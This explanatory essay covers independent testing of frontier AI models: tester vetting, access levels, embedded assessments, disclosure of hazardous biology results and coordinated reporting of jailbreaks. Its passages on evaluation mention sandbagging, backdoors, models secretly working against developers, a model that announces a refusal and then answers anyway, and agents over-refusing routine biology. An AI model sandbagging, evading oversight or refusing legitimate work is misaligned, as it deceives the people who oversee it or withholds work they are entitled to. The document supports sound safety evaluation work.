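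The US government already has some say over who gets access to AI models. It helps review the top level of Anthropic's cyber program. It also at one point placed export controls on Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organizations only after the government approved. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) listed licensing evaluators among the functions Congress might take over from the states. A government may know about links to weapons programs that a company or university can't see, and it can use security clearances. However, NTI notes that some foreign scientists would find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government. Researchers whose results might embarrass that government would also be wary of using it.

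It makes sense to divide the job of vetting testers between a neutral body and the company. The body could decide who qualifies, hear appeals, and consult a government about the few tests that might interest a weapons program. The company could still suspend a tester immediately, but would have to justify the suspension to the body. Because the company would hold the records of what the tester did, the body would need a right to see them to settle disputes.

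## How much of the model should an approved tester see?

Once a gatekeeper has approved a tester, the company still has to decide what to show them. A tester who sees too little may miss a dangerous ability, but greater access could let them leak secrets or misuse the model.

### What a chat window can't show

A model's refusals can hide what it can do, so testers of biological risks ask for helpful-only versions. A company can also steer a model away from a subject through its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers may never see. A tester who hasn't read those instructions could wrongly conclude that the model knows little about the subject. Charnock and colleagues point out that the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, can help testers distinguish a refusal or a poor attempt from a real limit.

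Small samples also make test results unreliable. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting each of 50 questions right. A tester who asks each question once will usually record a score between 17% and 43%. Rare behavior is even harder to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester who tries a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, though it would appear often across millions of users.

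Grey-box access can reduce this noise. A tester who can see the model's word probabilities (log-probabilities) can ask a multiple-choice question once and read off the model's chance of choosing the right answer. The tester can also multiply the probabilities of successive words to find the chance of a whole sentence, even one the model would almost never write. This method is less useful for testing whether a model can write a laboratory protocol, because a correct protocol can be phrased in countless ways.

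Testers also can't tell from a model's outputs what it would do after further training. Someone who steals a model can train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), and some companies let customers do this too. An evaluator who also fine-tunes the model can estimate the worst case more reliably.

White-box access is most useful for finding hidden problems. A model might have a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when a secret trigger appears in its input, or it might be sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test. A tester with white-box access can alter the model's internal activity and see whether a hidden ability appears. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on open models in which such methods found harmful behavior that ordinary prompting missed. However, they reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

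The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on catastrophic risk, similarly argues for access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. It cites METR's published experience as evidence that tests run through an ordinary interface miss some serious risks.

### Depth, information and time

Access to the model is only one of three things that Charnock and colleagues think an evaluator needs. The others are information and time.

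A company can tell testers what it trained the model on, how it sets the model up for customers, how it tested the model and which safeguards it added. Testers who know that the training data included a lot of virology, for instance, know to test what the model can do in that field. The company can share more or less detail on each subject. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI attested only that METR's findings did not contradict its own. It could have gone further by describing its methods, or further still by handing over full reports and transcripts.

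Evaluators have often had very little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They need longer to design a test for a new model, fix it when it breaks and run it again. But a long evaluation takes up the company's staff time and can delay a release, and the company may change the model before the evaluation ends.

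Giving testers more of one kind of access only partly makes up for restricting another. Log-probabilities can save a rushed evaluator some repeated sampling, but a team with four days can make little use of a thousand pages of documents. A backdoor is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for a tester who has all the training data.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match them to the grades of practice in the EU's code. Each level includes everything in the one before.

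| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs and chain of thought; helpful-only version; versions saved during training; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; log-probabilities; control over how the model picks words; the filters' responses | Full view of internal activity; custom training methods; direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data; system prompt; brief statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | Settings and tools used in deployment; detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data; full test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
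| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might fit | A minor update, or a model that poses low systemic risk | A significant jump in ability | A step-change in ability, a release that depends on the result, or reliable privacy tools |
| Grade in the EU code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation. The code doesn't precisely define "appropriate" access, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. They also worked from public information, so companies may privately give some evaluators more access than the levels suggest.

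AL1 is the lowest level of access, but it gives testers more than that suggests. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most about a quarter of the time AL1 requires. AL1 also includes access to the helpful-only model, so the risk of misuse is not necessarily low even at this level.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. AL2 seems a sensible target for tests involving pathogens, because fine-tuning is closer than prompting to what a determined attacker would do. The extra access in AL3 is worth its risks mainly when there is reason to suspect the model is hiding something.

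### Protecting weights and secrets

Companies fear deeper access largely because it could enable theft. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out the size of a commercial model's internal layers. Charnock and colleagues warn that a full view of internal activity could help someone reconstruct more of the model, perhaps even its weights. A thief with the weights could remove safeguards as freely as someone using an open-weight model.

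Information can leak too. An attacker could exploit the exact threshold at which a filter blocks a request, and an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally pass one company's know-how to a rival.

Companies can limit the risk to the weights by keeping the model on their own servers and giving the evaluator a controlled interface that returns log-probabilities or runs fine-tuning jobs. Companies have already offered both features to outsiders, so this method works at scale for much of AL2. But it does little to stop a malicious evaluator from misusing a helpful-only model, because the evaluator can still get dangerous answers through the interface and use them.

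Audit logs, which record who connected and what they did, help detect misuse. So do accounts that expire and rules that limit evaluators to the data they need. Other industries use these measures routinely, and AI companies could adopt them now. But someone may notice the misuse only after the evaluator has the answer.

Secure enclaves could in principle let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the company the test questions. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program without letting anyone look inside. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a company prove mathematically that a result came from a particular model without revealing the model. Neither is ready for routine use at scale. Charnock and colleagues say that these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and take less work to operate, and that enclaves still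 require all parties to be online at the same time.

The remaining option is for a company to bring evaluators into its building, where it can screen and escort them and make them use its own devices. This works today, but only for a few people at a time. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) that companies begin hosting evaluators immediately. They argue that working inside a company allows deeper access under stronger security controls. They want these assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

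### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation rather than defining levels of access. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on December 4, 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. The standard's 26 authors include people from Transluce, METR, SecureBio and AVERI. They also include Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the 2024 safe harbor proposal, so the standard did not come only from the safety-focused camp.

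Under AEF-1, an evaluator needs "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the right depth of access depends on the question. Seeing a model's outputs may be enough to test for racial bias, but if customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis. The company may not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and no payment may depend on the findings. Evaluators must disclose their methods, results and conflicts of interest, though they can withhold sensitive material.

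SecureBio follows the standard. It discloses which versions of a model it received and says in its public report if its access was inadequate. METR completed the AEF-1 checklist for its Frontier Risk Report, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also lists Transluce as an early adopter. All three belong to the Forum, so their example shows that evaluators can work under the standard, but not that companies will accept it from evaluators outside the Forum.

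The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is too weak on conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the Forum's 12 member organizations as closely tied to the AI industry through their donors and staff. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines the standard itself. The AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", which leaves out recent jobs and job offers. When METR assessed Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job at Anthropic, but the correct answer to the checklist question was still "No". The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

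The Forum could close that gap by adding a question about recent and prospective employment. Bak-Coleman's other complaint, that evaluators may soften their findings to be invited back, is harder to address. Deeper access makes that problem worse, because only the company that owns a closed model can let an evaluator see its internal activity.

### What OpenAI's assessors can see

The most detailed recent record of access comes from a program OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from the assessors' announcements and from passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire, one of the organizations involved, studies the internal workings of models.

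| Assessor | Question | Access | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)? | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers only that run |
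| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception? | Six weeks; a handful of models, with raw chains of thought | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models as they train? | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is a large improvement on less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goodfire also appears to have done the kind of white-box study of a closed model that no outside evaluator had tried as of January. But its work is less clearly independent. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman notes that OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025.

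The terms still fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own access as "not comparable". Transluce can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report its requests and OpenAI's refusals. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had stressed Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly, and Apollo is evidently using that right.

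OpenAI says it provides access "based on what each evaluation needs". This is ordinary security practice, and Charnock and colleagues recommended something similar in January. It works well when an evaluator has a fixed set of questions. But an investigator looking for unknown problems can't say in advance which records will matter, and a company that decides for them may unintentionally leave out the important ones. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks for the same access a highly privileged employee would have, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

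OpenAI says the four assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, and on safeguards. None of them tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Yet biological testing would suit an on-site arrangement particularly well. A virologist could question a helpful-only model on the company's devices, under supervision, and leave the transcripts in the building. The virologist could still remember a dangerous answer, but a stolen laptop or password would be much less of a threat.

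## How much of a hazardous test result should be published?

A virologist who tests a model and leaves the transcripts in the company's building still has a result to report. Companies usually summarize such results in a model report, or system card, released with the model. Readers have to judge from this summary whether the company's conclusion is sound, but a few of the details they need could also help an attacker.

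### What a score leaves out

Suppose a company reports that its new model scored 45% on a test of practical virology. If human experts average 25%, the model outscored them. If the model refused 40% of the questions and the company marked the refusals as wrong, the model answered 75% of the remaining questions correctly. If the testers asked each question once and gave the model no tools, a determined user might get much better answers.

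The format of a test matters too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3, a model released in April 2025. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an early version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asked them to choose one answer from several, so the newer model seemed no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both in its recommended format, in which a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Readers could spot the problem because OpenAI had said which format it used.

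Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The original report showed that Gemini was improving, but not that it had reached specialist level.

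Even a score with a human comparison can mislead if most of the questions have become too easy, because an average over all the questions can hide progress on the difficult ones. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in these tests now give evaluators little information, and that recent progress is concentrated in the difficult tasks.

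Very little of this is dangerous to publish. The experts' average score and the number of questions tell an attacker nothing about pathogens.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed sorting the details of biological tests into three tiers. The first is open to anyone. The second is for "trusted networks", which include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and key suppliers. The third is for those who must deal with the risk, such as the model's developer and sometimes a government agency.

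| Detail | What it tells a reader | How it could help an attacker | Forum's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of test, human scores, limitations | Whether the score is high and how reliable it is | Hardly at all | Public |
| Name of the model | Which product the result applies to | Points to a model with weak safeguards | Public, depending on the result |
| Example question | What the test measures and how hard it is | May contain hazardous facts | Public, with those facts removed |
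| Methods for drawing out the model's abilities | Whether a low score reflects a real limit | Can be reused on other questions | Trusted networks |
| Full threat model (who might attack, and how) | Whether the test is relevant | Resembles a plan | Trusted networks |
| Specific weakness in a model | Whether a safeguard really failed | Can be used immediately | Private |
| Private question sets | Whether the questions are any good | Shows what experts consider dangerous | Private |

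Test results can move an item to a stricter tier. If a model fails a test, the company can usually publish the main finding, but the Forum may want it withheld if it confirms a new biological threat. A weakness can move to a less strict tier once the developer has fixed it or after a set period (the Forum suggests 12 months).

The guidance is unclear about whether evaluators should name a publicly available model when they find a dangerous weakness in it. In one passage, the Forum says they should name publicly available models, because outside security experts can then help reduce the danger. In another, it says they should not publish a model's name if the model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

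Across all three tiers, the Forum wants information to spread more widely only when there is "high confidence" that this will not create a hazard. The best argument for this precaution is that a company can publish a withheld detail later but can't withdraw a published one. However, the Forum doesn't ask for similar confidence that withholding a detail is harmless, so it always favors secrecy when in doubt. Disagreement among its experts about the methods for drawing out a model's abilities was enough for it to put those methods in the second tier.

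This default benefits the public if it stops an attack, but it benefits AI companies more reliably. The tiers reflect discussions among the Forum's member companies, and the Forum cites commercial confidentiality as well as safety as reasons to withhold training data and specially made tests. A company whose model crosses a danger threshold can follow the guidance and publish little more than an overall risk level. The second tier also includes the company's competitors but excludes an independent researcher whom nobody in the network knows.

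The Forum reports that some experts think companies should disclose more when they claim that a model can't do something dangerous. Such a claim helps to justify a release, and a test that found no dangerous ability has probably produced less hazardous material. But to judge the claim, a reader mainly needs to know how hard the testers tried, and the Forum reserves most of that information for trusted networks. It does suggest that evaluators might publish how many hours they spent and the general kind of method they used, such as giving the model tools. Readers could then at least identify a test that took only a few hours.

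### A checklist for company reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) starts from what readers need, then makes exceptions for hazardous information. Its eight authors include people from METR, SecureBio and Stanford HAI, so the standard draws on both camps. They consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies.

STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, in chemistry and biology. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, how its makers built and graded it, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what the testers compared that performance with, and how the company interpreted the result. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so normally no more than 23 apply to one test. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.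 The points are for disclosure, so a company could score well with a report on a bad test if the report let readers see that the test was bad.

McCaslin and colleagues offer two ways of handling hazardous details. The first is redaction, which they illustrate with an invented question about how to enhance a pathogen, blacking out the names of the pathogen and the enhanced property. A reader can still see that the test requires step-by-step laboratory instructions, roughly how long a good answer is, and that the question is of about average difficulty. The second is attestation, in which the company gives the withheld details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. The company then loses no points for the omission.

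STREAM also asks companies to report what results would have changed their minds, and whether they told anyone this before testing. A company might register in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A company that waits until it has seen the score can set the threshold just above it. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests. Both deceived people deliberately, but a company can also shift a threshold without intending to deceive anyone.

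In October 2025 Reed and colleagues checked three company reports from that spring, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report even partly met the other seven.

The figure of 16 makes the companies' reporting look better than it was, because it combines the best parts of all three reports. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best result for any single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. These were also among the most detailed reports of the time. However, the companies wrote them before STREAM existed. All three reviewers had helped to write the standard and may have applied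 it strictly, though they invited the companies to object before settling the grades.

Much of what readers lacked in 2025 was safe to publish. The missing items included example questions, full details of how testers drew out the models' abilities, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Safety could explain the first two omissions, although a company could have redacted a question or asked an outsider to vouch for its methods. Safety is a poor explanation for the third, because a threshold such as "more than 60%" contains no biological information, and neither do the human scores missing from Google DeepMind's report.

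Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise for the reports of 2026. The closest equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3. For risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability evaluations and independent review, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four failed. These grades reflect both how well companies assess risk and how much they disclose, so they can't show whether reporting has improved since 2025. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a tool that would monitor public reporting continuously, reducing the need for one-off checks.

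Reporting on safeguards needs a similar standard. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies publish results on shared tests, including how often their safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, since one model may have strict filters on a public website and looser ones for approved customers.

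### What SecureBio leaves out of its reports

An outside evaluator can decide what to redact instead of the company. Under the principles SecureBio published in 2026, a developer sees a report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but not unfavorable results. SecureBio decides what is too hazardous to publish, using its BioTIER questions, advice from academics, civil society and governments, or both. If it redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

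That last rule is especially useful to readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction hides a pathogen's name or the study's main weakness. SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the company's so that the company can't take the findings out of context, and it corrects its mistakes publicly. But it promises this only for results where it considers disclosure appropriate, and no outsider confirms its judgement about which redactions matter.

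SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 shows how much an evaluator can safely disclose. It gives the dates of access (April 2 to 9, 2026) and the length of the virology test (322 questions), and it states that the model outscored every human expert who took the test. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning the model. The report also separates refusals from wrong answers. This matters because Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of one test on dangerous pathogens but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered.

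SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then gave much of the answer anyway. As an example, it published one such reply about protein design, replacing the dangerous purpose and the names of the recommended tools with neutral descriptions in brackets. Readers can see how the refusal failed without learning which tools to use.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a more hazardous finding. A helpful-only version of the model reliably found a way to get dangerous genetic sequences past software that a DNA supplier might use to screen orders. SecureBio's public summary doesn't name the method or the software, but it says that the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice, and that the version prepared for release refused the task. Those facts let readers judge how worried to be. A DNA supplier would have to find out privately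 whether its software was affected.

### BioTIER's dangerous questions

SecureBio guides its redactions with questions from BioTIER, its test of whether models refuse the right requests. Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026, *BioTIER*).

Its three sets of prompts resemble the Forum's tiers, with one for the public, one for trusted experts and one for almost nobody. The highest-risk set covers subjects such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens. Marshall and colleagues also want developers to remove material on these subjects from training data. The middle set covers legitimate research that could be exploited, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Some of the harmless prompts are intentionally close to the boundary.

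One advantage of using BioTIER to decide what to redact is that SecureBio wrote the list before it knew what a particular test would find. BioTIER helps less with attention hazards, because a report can name a model that is good at evading DNA screening without answering any of the dangerous questions.

Marshall and colleagues gave 52 models every prompt ten times. On the 398 prompts in the two riskier sets, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered the smallest share of harmless prompts, 76.3%, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes were mostly on prompts close to the boundary. Every open-weight model refused less than half of the risky prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398, so an attacker would have little need to try several models.

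The researchers tested four models again on July 2, 2026 and found that three had changed considerably since May.

| Model | Risky prompts refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini improved because Google added a filter outside the model, and it still answered harmless prompts almost as often as before. A published refusal rate can therefore be out of date within weeks, so readers need to know the test date as well as the model's name.

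They also need to know which other models the company chose for comparison. Beam's developer reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that the model refused 64.6% of the risky prompts, the second-best result among 13 models. But at least 15 of the models that Marshall and colleagues tested did better, eight of them by more than 25 percentage points.

BioTIER records only whether a model answers, so a confident but useless reply counts the same as a dangerous one. It uses single questions in English and includes no jailbreak attempts. Several AI companies helped pay for it, though Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no influence on the content.

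Marshall and colleagues found that nearly all the models' safeguards missed one high-risk subject, and most of the models answered every question about it. They withheld the name of the subject but named the models that refuse least. Withholding the subject makes sense, because naming it would tell attackers what to ask. Naming the models also helps attackers choose one, but anyone could learn much the same by trying a few, and Marshall and colleagues hope that a public ranking will push developers to improve. That hope is more realistic for models whose developers can add a filter overnight than for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

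### Does secrecy protect weak science?

Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a test they can't see. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons in so little detail that, as Reed and colleagues complain, readers couldn't tell whether it tested memory or planning. The flaw in the o3 comparison was found only because OpenAI had disclosed the format.

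Independent evaluators can create the same problem. SecureBio concludes from BioTIER that refusing legitimate science is a "minority failure mode", but Wintermute and colleagues found that some AI agents refused most of the routine biology tasks they were given. Both findings could be right, since BioTIER uses direct questions and the other study used longer research tasks. The two teams may also disagree about what counts as legitimate, because BioTIER counts refusing questions about virus engineering as correct for general users. Readers would have to compare the questions and tasks to find out, and both teams restrict access to most of them. Marshall and colleagues share their data on request with organizations that have a track record in AI safety research, which may exclude the sceptical biologists best placed to challenge their conclusions.

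Defenders of secrecy reply that trusted reviewers can check what the public can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential, so auditors need deep, secure access to them. There is some evidence that this works. By reading transcripts and notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found the mistaken DNA choices in Active Site's trial, which the published totals could not have revealed.

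The reply is weaker when the few reviewers all rely on the same material. All three company reports from 2025 used some version of SecureBio's virology test. An error in its answer key would have distorted all three, and a reviewer who trusted the key would have missed it. STREAM asks companies to say whether independent experts checked the key, which would reduce this risk without revealing the answers.

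An attestation also has to be detailed enough to be useful. Readers learn little more from a statement that the testing "followed best practice" than from the company's own assurance. Reviewers could safely add what they saw, what the company withheld from them, whether they reran any of the tests, and whether they disagreed among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, but only "where appropriate". If the company decides when a review is appropriate, it can avoid one for the result it least wants examined.

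## How should a dangerous flaw be reported?

Some findings are too urgent to save for a published report. If a tester discovers a prompt that makes several chatbots explain how to grow a dangerous virus, anyone else who discovers it can use it the same day. The tester needs to know whom to tell, what to tell them and how long to keep the flaw secret. Software security researchers have a routine for this called coordinated disclosure. AI companies have largely copied it, although it fits their products less well.

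### Four steps for a software bug

Suppose a researcher finds that a hospital's booking system will show any patient's records to someone who changes one number in the web address.

1. The researcher privately tells the company that makes the system how to reproduce the problem and which versions have it.
2. The company's engineers reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is.
3. They write a fix, and the hospitals install it.
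4. The researcher publishes the details once the fix is available or an agreed deadline has passed.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which can pass on a report when a flaw affects several companies, normally allows 45. Without a deadline, a company could ignore the flaw for years while the researcher stayed silent. Publication gives hospitals a reason to install the update and lets other software makers check for the same mistake. The published details are of little use against anyone who has updated.

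### Why AI flaws are harder to report

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who finds one should warn all the companies. The companies' rules can make this harder. Someone who wins OpenAI's biological bug bounty with a prompt that also works on Claude may need OpenAI's permission to warn Anthropic, because of OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's disclosure policy likewise restricts warning OpenAI about a flaw found in Claude.

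It is also hard to tell whether a company has fixed a flaw in an AI model. An engineer can stop software from exposing patients' records by correcting the faulty line of code, but a model's answer to a question about a toxin doesn't come from any single line. The company can add a filter or train the model to refuse, but a reworded prompt may still get through. Safeguards can also weaken later, as GPT-5.5's did between May and July 2026.

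Describing a flaw can also help others exploit it. A researcher can warn hospitals about the flaw in the booking page without explaining how to exploit it, but a jailbreak is a piece of text, so a full description of it is a working copy. A transcript about a pathogen is hazardous too, though the company may need it to confirm the finding. A sensible first message would name the model, the date and the general type of problem, and offer the rest through a secure channel.

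These difficulties help explain why proposed deadlines differ so much. The European Union's code of practice normally lets a company delay publication by at most 30 business days, while the Frontier Model Forum suggests that a weakness kept private might be shared more widely after 12 months. Twelve months is far too long for a filter that a company can update overnight, but when a flaw affects five companies' models, 30 business days may be too short.

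### Who can use each reporting channel?

A researcher with something to report in 2026 has several possible places to take it.

| Channel | Who can use it | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A company's disclosure program | People who find a security flaw or jailbreak in its products | Auditors whose findings don't count as vulnerabilities, and people in countries the company doesn't serve |
| A biological bug bounty | Applicants the company accepts and red teamers it invites | Rejected applicants, and people who won't sign a nondisclosure agreement |
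| Sharing within the Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Independent researchers and developers outside the Forum |
| Government contacts | Mostly large developers and experts whom officials know | Researchers without contacts, and foreigners who don't trust that government |

The Forum's members have agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. This exchange could be the quickest way to deal with a jailbreak that affects several of them, but an independent researcher can't start it or check that it happened. HackerOne's safe harbor protects some researchers from legal action, but it doesn't give them anyone else to report a flaw to.

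The CERT Coordination Center is more open to reports from strangers. In April 2025 it published a note about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The center is well suited to reports of that kind, but its expertise is in software, and judging whether a model's advice about a virus is dangerous requires a virologist.

### A gap in DNA screening

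In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein designer David Baker used AI to rewrite the genetic code for a known toxin. According to The Tech (2025), they sent the results to four DNA synthesis companies, and nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed the companies' screening.

They had done this for a workshop at the University of Washington that October. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, brought their paper to the workshop and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. The advice was good, but they got it because the right official happened to attend.

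A larger team, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), then found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the screening software failed to flag thousands of redesigned sequences. The 12 authors included people who develop that software or work for companies that use it, so the people best able to fix the flaw knew about it long before the public did. They deployed patches before the study appeared in *Science* in October 2025, almost two years after the workshop. Wittmann and colleagues report that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original proteins. They don't claim that the software now catches everything, and a patch doesn't help if a supplier doesn't install it or doesn't screen its orders.

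The published paper describes the weakness but leaves out the team's most sensitive data and methods. Scientists who want those must apply to IBBIS, an international biosecurity body, which considers who they are and what they plan to do, and applies stricter conditions to more hazardous material. A sceptic can therefore ask to check the work without needing Microsoft's approval.

The team used open-source protein design software, so other people could have found the gap during those two years. Keeping quiet helped mainly because the team spent the time on repairs.

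### A signature scheme nobody was using

A digital signature lets a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard for signatures that would resist attacks by quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, found a much better attack on it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

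HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in very many dimensions. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that an attacker can use a symmetry in the lattice to recover the secret key by solving a standard lattice problem in about half as many dimensions. This reduces the estimated work of attacking HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to attack.

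Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June and gave advance copies of its paper to the US government and industry partners. On July 28 it published the full paper with demonstration code and notified the public mailing list of NIST, the agency running the competition. HAWK's designers helped verify the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

Full publication made the result easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run such an attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. This helps a lot when an AI model has done most of the work. Anthropic also published a subtler attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, and two of its researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident that Claude's method was correct.

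Anthropic stressed that HAWK was not in use and that no production software would have to change. This is the obvious reason for publishing everything, though Anthropic did not explicitly give it as one. The competition exists to find weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme, and the attack put nobody's data at risk. HAWK's designers could have restored its security by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of its appeal.

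The attack would probably not have stayed secret for long. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that two cryptographers, Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already made progress towards it. Van Gent thinks they were missing "only one modest step", and a human reached similar results later that week. Anthropic's announcement may have helped by showing that there was something to find, which is how an attention hazard works, although it did no harm here.

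In July Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that mattered immediately in the real world, and thought that academia, government and industry should help answer. Within months Anthropic had such a flaw or something close to one.

### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

On December 2, 2026, US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) still urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

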